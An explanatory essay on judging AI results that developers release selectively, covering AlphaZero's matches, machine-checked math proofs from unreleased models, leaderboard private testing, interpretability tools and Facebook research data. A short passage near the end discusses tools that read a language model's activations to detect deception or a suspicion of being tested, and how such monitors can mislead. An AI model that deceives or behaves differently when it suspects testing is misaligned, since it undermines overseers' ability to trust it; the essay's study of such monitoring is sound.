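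This is a reasonable defence of how DeepMind used the ten games in the preprint. DeepMind called them examples and gave the score of the match they came from. Lack of space is a weaker excuse, because the moves of 100 games fit in a small text file. Even one draw and one loss from the 1,200-game set would have helped readers see where AlphaZero struggled, and DeepMind could have added a sentence to the preprint explaining how it chose the ten.

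### A thousand games under new conditions

DeepMind published the full evaluation in *Science* in December 2018. The accompanying announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports a new match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew 839. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide that time freely among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in a major computer chess championship. According to the chess news site ChessBase, Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one in the preprint, and tables of perfect play for endgames with few pieces.

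| Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | AlphaZero's score | Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten released in 2017 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | No finite value |
| 2017 match | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| 2017, from 12 set openings | 290 | 886 | 24 | 61% | 78 |
| 2018 match | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57% | 52 |

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish roughly halved between the 2017 and 2018 matches. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the games were independent, the 95% range for the lead is about 68 to 134 Elo points in 2017 and 44 to 60 in 2018. AlphaZero's 2018 score of 57.45% gives a lead of 52 Elo points, not the 104 that ChessBase reported when it described the result as roughly the same as before. As Romstad had expected, draws became more common, rising from 72% to 84% of games. Several conditions changed at once, so the results don't show how much each change mattered.

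AlphaZero's unbeaten record in 2017 was also less impressive than it looked, because zero losses in 100 games is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 3%. It lost 0.6% of its games in the 2018 match, and a program with that loss rate has about a 55% chance of playing 100 games without losing.

DeepMind ran further matches to address other complaints. AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It also won matches that started from common human openings and from the openings used in the 2016 computer championship. The critics were right that the first match put Stockfish at a disadvantage, but AlphaZero was still stronger after DeepMind fixed most of the problems.

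Hardware is harder to equalise, because the two programs suit different kinds of chips. But DeepMind also tested AlphaZero with less thinking time than Stockfish. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time and lost with a thirtieth. Cutting a program's time to a tenth is roughly like running it on hardware a tenth as fast, so AlphaZero's hardware advantage would have to be more than about tenfold to explain the result.

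DeepMind also released 210 games, including draws and losses. McGourty reports that 110 came from the main match and 100 from the match with championship openings. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler picked his ten favourites from each group. Silver and colleagues' announcement doesn't explain how DeepMind chose the other 100 from the main match, so outsiders couldn't treat them as a random sample. They could at least study how AlphaZero lost and how it played in some games with openings it hadn't chosen.

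Outsiders needed access to the program to answer other questions. Stockfish 10 had just come out, and McGourty noted that it might do better against AlphaZero, but only DeepMind could arrange that match. Outsiders also could not give AlphaZero a position of their own, rerun a lost game with more thinking time, or search for positions it consistently misjudged. DeepMind released pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but not a working program. Volunteers used the published descriptions to build their own version, Leela Chess Zero. According to ChessBase, DeepMind already had a stronger AlphaZero than the one in the paper.

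### What the games revealed about style

Players were at least as interested in how AlphaZero won as in how often. Illescas thought it gave up pieces for long-term advantages, as human masters do. He compared its play with White to Kasparov's and its solid play with Black to that of another former champion, Anatoly Karpov. He concluded from the ten games that "AZ plays close to perfection."

The ten games show that AlphaZero can win by sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, but not that it usually plays this way. Ten wins also can't show that a program is close to perfect, because its mistakes are most likely to be in the games it failed to win.

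One of Illescas's inferences about openings also looks doubtful given later data. He thought AlphaZero had learned that moving the king's pawn two squares was a poor first move for White. His main evidence was a set of charts showing how often AlphaZero had reached 12 openings while training. He also pointed out that the pawn move began only two of the ten games, and that AlphaZero won both with Black. But Stockfish had White in those two games, so it chose the first move. McGourty reports that, by the end of training, AlphaZero's most common three-move opening in games against itself was the Berlin Defence, which begins with the same move.

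The broader description of AlphaZero's style held up better. Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of its games for their book *Game Changer*, far more than the 210 that DeepMind made public. In the 2018 announcement, Sadler describes pieces that "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power." He says that AlphaZero gives less weight to the number of pieces on the board than to their activity, and that it plays this way in a wide range of openings.

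The games from the championship openings are a useful check on that last claim, because AlphaZero didn't choose the opening moves. One of Sadler's favourites started with the Leningrad Dutch, which the organisers had imposed, and still featured a series of sacrifices. This makes it less likely that the style in the ten games came from a few favourable openings or from Stockfish's lack of an opening book. But Sadler chose that game because he liked it, so it can't show how often AlphaZero plays like that.

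The wider release also showed AlphaZero under pressure, which the first ten games had not. The first of Sadler's videos about the new games covers a draw in which AlphaZero had to defend. McGourty writes that AlphaZero looked vulnerable when it played Black in the championship openings, or when it had at most a thirtieth of Stockfish's time.

In an editorial that ChessBase quotes, Kasparov recalls the common belief that machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring, with mostly drawn games. He liked that AlphaZero seemed risky and aggressive instead, and since it had taught itself, he wrote that "its style reflects the truth." Yet 84% of its games in the main match were draws. Many of those may have been exciting, but to find out how often AlphaZero played aggressively, someone would have to count sacrifices in a random sample of its games, including draws, and do the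 same for Stockfish. Later researchers who worked with DeepMind could also look inside the network for the chess concepts behind its moves.

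## Published results from language models outsiders cannot run

AlphaZero stayed on DeepMind's computers, so outsiders had to judge it from what the company released. Developers have introduced language models in the same way. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model and published sample texts, including a news story about unicorns that speak English. OpenAI labelled the story "machine-written, 10 tries", so readers could take into account that OpenAI had chosen it from ten attempts. For a video released in December 2023, Google gave its Gemini model still frames and written prompts, then cut the waiting time and shortened the answers. In the video, Gemini seemed to chat about a live camera feed.

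Much of what developers published in 2026 consists of mathematical proofs, which outsiders can check more thoroughly. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the papers to an "internal frontier model" that the company had not yet released.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Many of these papers came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Anyone can rerun the check. If the proof passes, the theorem is true as stated in Lean, whether a model, a mathematician or both wrote the proof.

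In late October, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can concentrate, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It also announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps, and under the hypothesis every method needs exponential time. A day later, Anthropic posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with its own Lean proof. The o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

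Readers can accept these theorems without trusting either company. But Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means the same thing as the English sentence in an announcement, so a person has to compare them. The comparison is easy for some results. One paper in the October release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for rigging. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

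In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the paper and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Its time bound is weaker than the one in the paper's main theorem but still enough to refute the hypothesis. For the 372 problems as a whole, Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

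They also counted complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the results, so mathematicians have to read the rest. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Some of the proofs also depend on others from the same release. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, but it relies on two other new results that outsiders hadn't confirmed, and a mistake in either would leave a gap in its proof.

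A correct proof may also have been published before. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), the model had found existing answers on the internet. Lean would have accepted those proofs too, because it checks only whether a proof is valid. Showing that a result is new requires people who know the literature or a thorough search of it.

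A theorem can also be true without being useful. Szeider worked out how large a 3-SAT problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm uses a better method than trying every possibility. For the faster of the paper's two versions, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof overturns a central assumption of complexity theory, but it is not evidence that the model can write a better program for the 3-SAT problems that engineers solve.

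Readers may also learn little about why a theorem is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading OpenAI's solution to a problem in Yuen's field. The paper had pages of routine setup, and the main idea appeared deep inside, without comment. Yuen adds that the Lean version gave no understanding at all. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI called its late October manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to work through them.

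### Attempts, failures and cost

These proofs are strong evidence that the models can do research mathematics. OpenAI's own mathematicians could conceivably have written one of them in secret, but hardly hundreds across most areas of the subject. A Lean file contains no record of failed attempts, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to learn how often the models succeed. Its disclosures varied a lot over three months.

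| Release in 2026 | Problems tried | Reported cost or computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten proofs, about 1 August | No figure | Under $2,000 for each proof |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | All open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others | About 300 billion output tokens in total |
| 372 problems, 6 October | About 4,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result |

The October figures are the most informative. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The success rate is about 6% counting only full solutions, and about 4% counting only results that had complete Lean proofs as of 10 October, which is still remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open.

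Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Both figures can be accurate if the earlier problems were easier or if the model ran for longer on them. So anyone predicting how the model will do on a new problem also needs to know how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

The success rate per run depends on how many times OpenAI ran the model on each problem. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. If OpenAI ran the model once on each problem, 9% is also the success rate per run. If it ran the model five times on each, and every problem was equally hard, the rate per run would be about 2%.

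The next day, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the model's failure rate, architecture or training. He overstates the point about the failure rate, since OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported as 4,000. His complaint about the architecture and training is better founded.

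Marcus mainly worries that the model may be good only where a program like Lean can check the answer. It might have written each proof in one attempt, or tried thousands of variations until Lean accepted one. The second method wouldn't carry over to law or medicine, where no such checker exists. OpenAI's releases contain some evidence against this. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof when they came out, so Lean can't have approved them in full beforehand. In the Navier–Stokes project, the agents reached a proof first, and a different model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. But OpenAI may still have used Lean heavily in training, and outsiders can't tell from the papers whether it did.

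The cost figures have a similar gap. After the August release, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI gave a price for each of its ten proofs but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a proof. If the company tried only ten problems, each proof cost at most $2,000. If it tried 500 and spent $2,000 on each, the ten proofs cost an average of $100,000.

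Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the average October result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. OpenAI tried almost 11 problems for every result it published. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the average cost per published result was about $1,100 to $11,000. The failures may well have cost more, because a model that finds a proof can stop early. Some results were also unusually expensive. The zeta function proof didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

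OpenAI has also run an unreleased model on problems it didn't choose. Leading mathematicians set ten research problems for the First Proof challenge, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes running the model on all ten and sharing the attempts. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but OpenAI couldn't leave out failed attempts without people noticing. In contrast, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026, OpenAI described the test that produced the proof as an evaluation on "a collection of Erdős problems". Several outside mathematicians checked the proof, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate from that description because it doesn't give the number of problems.

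OpenAI's October release was more open than its August one, partly because the company had begun consulting an independent group of mathematicians. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced the group in September, when the model had already resolved more than 100 open problems. But the complaints continued into November, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) blamed the company's "lack of transparency" for problems that had lasted two months.

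### How much people helped

A proof that a model finds alone is better evidence of its ability than one it finds with a mathematician's guidance over several weeks. The finished text looks the same either way, so outsiders need the prompts, any later messages from staff, and the model's own reasoning to tell the two apart.

OpenAI released the prompt behind an earlier proof, and Scientific American showed it to Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. Sutherland said most of it was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. It also included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 agents. The people who wrote the prompt therefore supplied a way of working, but they seem to have contributed little of the mathematics. The proof is still evidence about the model together with that setup, and a user who types only the question into a chat window may get worse results.

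For the October release, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI wrongly calls these summaries "reasoning traces". The August release included a similar document, in which a model used unpublished reasoning to reconstruct how each proof was developed. Such summaries can help a mathematician follow an argument, but they are poor evidence of how the model works because they can leave out dead ends, lucky guesses and ideas the model took from a paper it had found.

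Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October with no human input. If the date is right, that was ten days before OpenAI announced its own refutation. Outsiders can verify the algorithm but have to take the date and the lack of human input on trust. A developer can easily make at least the date checkable by publishing a digital fingerprint of the proof file on the day it is finished. Anyone can later confirm that the released file matches the fingerprint.

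People also help a model by choosing which problem it works on. They had less opportunity to do this with the 4,000 problems in October than they would with a single famous problem, because no one could have had inside knowledge about most of them. But the choice of problem became part of a dispute about OpenAI's best-known result of the year.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down in finite time, forming a singularity where the solution is no longer smooth. The company published the proof on 8 September, along with a version in Lean,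 a proof-checking language.

OpenAI was unusually open about the effort involved. The agents took about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages about this problem, using some 130 billion output tokens of the roughly 300 billion used for all the problems in the project. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. The internal model may cost more or less to run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company estimated the cost at "millions of dollars" and that roughly 10,000 agents were at work.

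Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had also been working on closely related problems for almost a year. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says that it started its project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

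Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had seen the Codex sessions, which contained all the drafts. By Buckmaster's account, the company answered that the model had not looked up user data. Buckmaster then asked about training and got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

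Any expert can settle part of the dispute by comparing the published papers. OpenAI says that the two teams' proofs differ significantly and that the teams proved different results about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. If the arguments are different, direct copying is very unlikely.

A comparison can't rule out a weaker influence, such as the model learning from the drafts which approaches were promising. The dates don't rule it out either, because OpenAI has said that it began training the model on 28 August, 13 days after the breakthrough, when drafts from that period already existed. This influence is only a possibility, and nothing in the public record shows that the drafts were in the training data. To find out whether they influenced the model, someone would have to search that data for the Codex sessions and, if they turned up, retrain the model without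 them at enormous expense.

The rumour may have mattered more than the data. A team that believes a famous problem has just been solved will spend millions of dollars on it, and may keep going when it would otherwise have given up. Willison compares this to computer security, where news that a program has an unknown flaw can be enough for others to find it with AI agents. The model still had to find a proof, but the episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI's system would have identified the problem as solvable and solved it without the rumour.

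### Trying the same problems on available models

Outsiders can take the problems an unreleased model is reported to have solved and give them to models they can run. If an ordinary model also solves one, the published result is weaker evidence that the unreleased model is special.

One of the ten August proofs showed that at least one group, a structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry, can't be approximated in a certain way by simpler ones. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi relays a report that two available models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, then proved the same thing in their normal chat interfaces. Mathematicians had already become less impressed by the result's novelty. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that it had seemed stunning until he and some colleagues studied it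 as they would a human paper and found that it mostly combined ideas from existing work.

Yuen's experience suggests the opposite. GPT-5.5 had made little progress on Yuen's problem about a month before OpenAI's new model solved it. The comparison is useful because neither Yuen nor GPT-5.5 could have had access to the solution at that point.

Tests run after publication are harder to interpret. A model with web access may find the published proof. Even if the model has no web access, the person writing the prompt knows that the problem is solvable and whether the answer is yes or no, and a prompt such as "prove that such a group exists" removes much of the difficulty. The tester may also try many times and report only the success. A failure can mislead too, if the tester gives the available model one short attempt and the developer gave its own model hours and dozens of agents.

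Testing another model only on problems that the developer's model solved biases the comparison in the developer's favour. Suppose two models each have an independent 10% chance of solving any given problem. The developer of the first tries 4,000 problems and publishes about 400 solutions. If outsiders then give those 400 problems to the second model, it will solve about 40. The first model seems ten times better, but only because the test leaves out every problem it failed on. A fair comparison needs all 4,000 problems or a random sample of them. The second model's successes still show that it can solve those problems, provided it had no access to the published answers.

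### Scores from versions the public never sees

Developers also report unreleased models' scores on public rankings. The best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

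If all 27 versions were equally good and luck moved each rating by about ten points (one standard deviation), the highest-rated one would score about 20 points too high on average. The versions also differed in quality, so part of its lead would be real. Readers of the ranking couldn't separate luck from quality because they didn't know the other 26 versions existed.

Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the ranking's votes, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company with more of this data can train its models on the kinds of prompts that Arena users write. That may raise their ratings without making them better at anything else.

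The ranking's operators rejected much of this. They said that any developer could submit several versions, that they published scores only for models the public could use, and that new votes after a release would correct a lucky early score. They also disputed the paper's figures on open models. New votes on a fixed model do remove luck over time, but they don't remove the advantage of having tried 27 versions to learn what voters like, and they help only if the ranked model is the one people get. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version that Meta let people download was different, and it ranked far lower when the operators added it.

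## Analysis tools built by the developer

Published proofs and scores show outsiders only what the developer picked. An analysis tool lets them browse, so they may find a pattern or weakness that nobody at the company pointed out. But the developer has usually set the inputs, the measurements and the version of the system in advance, and a wrong or unusual choice affects everyone who relies on the tool.

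### AlphaGo Teach

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player of the board game Go, in May 2017. DeepMind then retired the program without releasing it. In December the company launched AlphaGo Teach, a website for exploring the program's evaluations of Go openings. Yicai Global reported that this fulfilled a promise DeepMind had made after the match.

According to DeepMind's text on the site, the tool covered 6,000 popular opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and 75 that AlphaGo had played against people. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's creators, wrote in an announcement that a user reposted in the forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* that AlphaGo had extended each sequence by 20 moves, which brought the total to about 370,000 positions.

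Each move on the board came with AlphaGo's estimate of Black's chance of winning. DeepMind calculated each estimate by running a separate search of 10 million simulations from the position after that move, which took about ten minutes. In each simulation, the program follows one line of play and estimates who is ahead. The search is partly random, so AlphaGo's preferred move didn't always have the best estimated chance of winning.

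The 10 million simulations all rely on the same program's evaluations, so their margin of error can't be calculated as if they were independent coin tosses, which would give about 0.03 percentage points. If AlphaGo evaluates a type of position incorrectly, extra simulations may repeat the mistake. One forum member noticed that common human moves often scored only about a point below AlphaGo's choice. Another suspected that even a four-point difference was within the margin of error. DeepMind could have settled this by repeating some searches several times and publishing the spread of results.

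The percentages are also hard to apply to human games. A player called gowan asked whether they meant a weak player's chance of winning or AlphaGo's. They more likely refer to AlphaGo's, since they come from its own search. Another member pointed out that an opening mistake hardly matters between humans if only a superhuman player can exploit it.

Strong players still learned from the tool. lightvector, an experienced amateur, found moves worth trying in familiar openings, including some lightvector would have rejected as bad. Within weeks, Ke Jie was reportedly frustrated that an opponent had memorised AlphaGo's lines, and he departed from those lines early to look for an advantage.

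Users of DeepMind's tool could look up only the positions DeepMind had included. About 2.9 million different positions can arise after only three moves, even if rotations and mirror images count as one. Most involve bad moves, but a learner often needs to know how to punish a bad move. The tool also covered only the opening and didn't explain its recommendations. It used AlphaGo Master, although DeepMind had already published results from a stronger version, AlphaGo Zero, that preferred different openings. Korean professionals could soon study their own games with ELF OpenGo, an open program from Facebook AI (2019).

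### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's researchers could examine AlphaZero's network directly. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess ideas in the network, which was trained without human games. They tested 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops, along with parts of the formula Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions.

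Their main method was the linear probe. Each chess position produces 16,384 activations in each of the network's 20 main layers. A probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds the results to predict, for example, how safe the king is. The team trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They repeated this for every layer and for checkpoints throughout training, which showed where and when each concept became easy to predict.

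Many concepts became much easier to predict from AlphaZero's network after about 32,000 of the million training steps. According to the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probes in the later part of the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned something that made those concepts easier to predict.

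A successful probe doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something that usually accompanies it, as an exposed king often accompanies an active enemy queen. To test this, researchers could alter the relevant activations and see whether AlphaZero chose different moves. However, McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can push the network into states it doesn't normally enter.

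Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, received 100 games from each of three pairings of successive AlphaZero checkpoints and studied them before he saw the other results. He thought AlphaZero first learned what the pieces were worth, then improved at king safety and at judging which attacks would work. This roughly matches the order the researchers found when they used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations.

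Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy, so the team generated new games to test this. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in tactical openings and 343 in quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The first difference, 22 points, is small enough to be chance, and the second, 29 points, gives his idea only modest support. An outsider with the same suspicion could not have had those games generated.

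The researchers could also retrain AlphaZero. In one well-known position, the versions from two of four training runs played the Berlin Defence about 90% of the time, while the other two played it less than 8%. The Berlin's popularity in AlphaZero's earlier self-play games may therefore have been due to chance in one training run.

DeepMind put some data online, including AlphaZero's opening preferences, but not the weights. The paper says sharing them would be "technically infeasible at present." Outsiders can apply the method to Leela, the open program modelled on AlphaZero, to see whether the general finding holds, but they can't check AlphaZero's own figures. For example, the paper reports 52 wins, 20 draws and eight losses in one of Kramnik's 100-game pairings, a total of only 80 games.

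### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that people already know how to define. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find new ones. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected.

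They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Many lists satisfy this condition, so the team chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use few activations. They reversed the inequality for concepts about avoiding something.

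They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving that concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They tested the rest for novelty by checking whether each concept fitted the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, and 27.1% failed. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

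Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. The 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advances a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move later makes a queen sacrifice work.

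All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The experiment doesn't establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier checkpoint, they compared concept examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they didn't make this comparison for the grandmasters. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

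Outsiders can check much of this because the paper includes all the puzzles. They can use other chess programs to check whether AlphaZero's moves are best, or give the puzzles to new players and have half of them study unrelated AlphaZero games instead. They can't repeat the search for concepts, since DeepMind withheld the code and most of the games as proprietary. It also withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy. Even the grandmasters couldn't try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, though the researchers suggest allowing this as a next step.

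### Tools for looking inside language models

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its flagship, Gemini. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text. Related tools called transcoders help researchers trace how some features lead to others. In 2025, Anthropic released open circuit-tracing software that graphs these connections in models anyone can download.

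Few outsiders could build such tools. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* reports that producing the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Outsiders can download them or browse features in a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. With the weights of both the model and the tools, they can also choose their own inputs.

The results still apply only to Gemma. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) wrongly describes the tools as interpreting Gemini 3. Some findings may carry over to Gemini, but outsiders can't check that without access to its internals.

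Researchers can mistake errors in these tools for facts about the model. An autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so a researcher who finds no feature for deception may conclude that the model has no such concept when the tool missed it. Researchers can estimate how much is missing by feeding the reconstructed activations back into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several, so the number of concepts a model seems to have depends partly on the size of the tool.

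The problem of selected examples also affects feature labels. Feature viewers typically show the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If those passages are all about contracts, a "contracts" label looks convincing, even if most of the feature's activations are weak responses to formal writing of any kind. A random sample of the passages that activate it would better show what it typically responds to. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that a new training method helps the autoencoders "resolve flaws", so some earlier findings may have reflected flaws in the tools.

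Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for turning Claude's activations into text. An autoencoder converts data into another form and tries to rebuild the original from it. When that form is text, a good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true.

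When a tool reports that a model suspects it is being tested, the tool may have detected that suspicion in the model's activations or inferred it from the topic of the conversation. The report would read the same either way. Even a fairly accurate tool can mislead when the behaviour is rare. If ten conversations in 10,000 are deceptive, and the tool flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it flags about 109 conversations, of which only nine are deceptive.

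Anthropic's staff can follow up a suspicious translation with other tests on the same model. Outsiders who receive only the translated text can't.

### Facebook's data for academics

Social media researchers have already learned how far an error in company data can spread. In 2020, Facebook gave academics a data set through Social Science One, a research consortium. infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* says the data set covered 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times. Researchers knew about this threshold and could study how it affected their results.

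Researchers using Facebook's data didn't know that about half of its US users were missing. The company told them in September 2021 that it had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leanings, according to *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. If political links made up 10% of what the included users saw and 2% of what an equally active missing half saw, the data would show 10% when the true figure was 6%, and collecting more links from the included users would not correct the error.

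ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, with discovering the error. Engadget explained that he could find it because Facebook had published a separate transparency report that August. Shortly before the company admitted the error, a spokesperson had cited studies of the faulty data to Business Insider to cast doubt on independent research about misinformation. The Independent quoted Cody Buntain, one of the affected academics, as saying that researchers "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data."

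A later dispute concerned experiments that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran with academics around the 2020 US election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* explains that the academics had the final say on the analysis plan, but Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People with the algorithmic feed saw less content from untrustworthy sources.

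Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the algorithm wasn't in its usual state. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to limit unreliable election news. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, says that these cut the amount of misinformation users saw by at least 24%. If the normal algorithm showed 100 misinformation posts for every 90 in the chronological feed, a 24% cut to the algorithmic feed alone would leave it with 76. The algorithm would then appear to reduce users' exposure to misinformation, although it normally increases it.

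The researchers replied in a letter to *Science*. Their comparison can still be valid for the weeks they studied, because they assigned users to the feeds at random. The critics' main concern was that readers would apply the result to other periods. Meta had publicly announced the change to its algorithm, but the project's independent observer said the researchers hadn't discussed it much, Courthouse News reported. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), another letter, criticizes the project from the other side. It disputes a different study from the project, which had blamed Facebook's algorithm for increasing political segregation.

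### What makes a tool checkable

Outsiders who can choose the inputs can test a tool on cases where they already know the answer. A Go player could enter a position with a proven win and check whether the estimated chance of winning is close to 100%. Someone checking a feature labelled "French text" could try new French sentences, then Spanish ones and English sentences about France.

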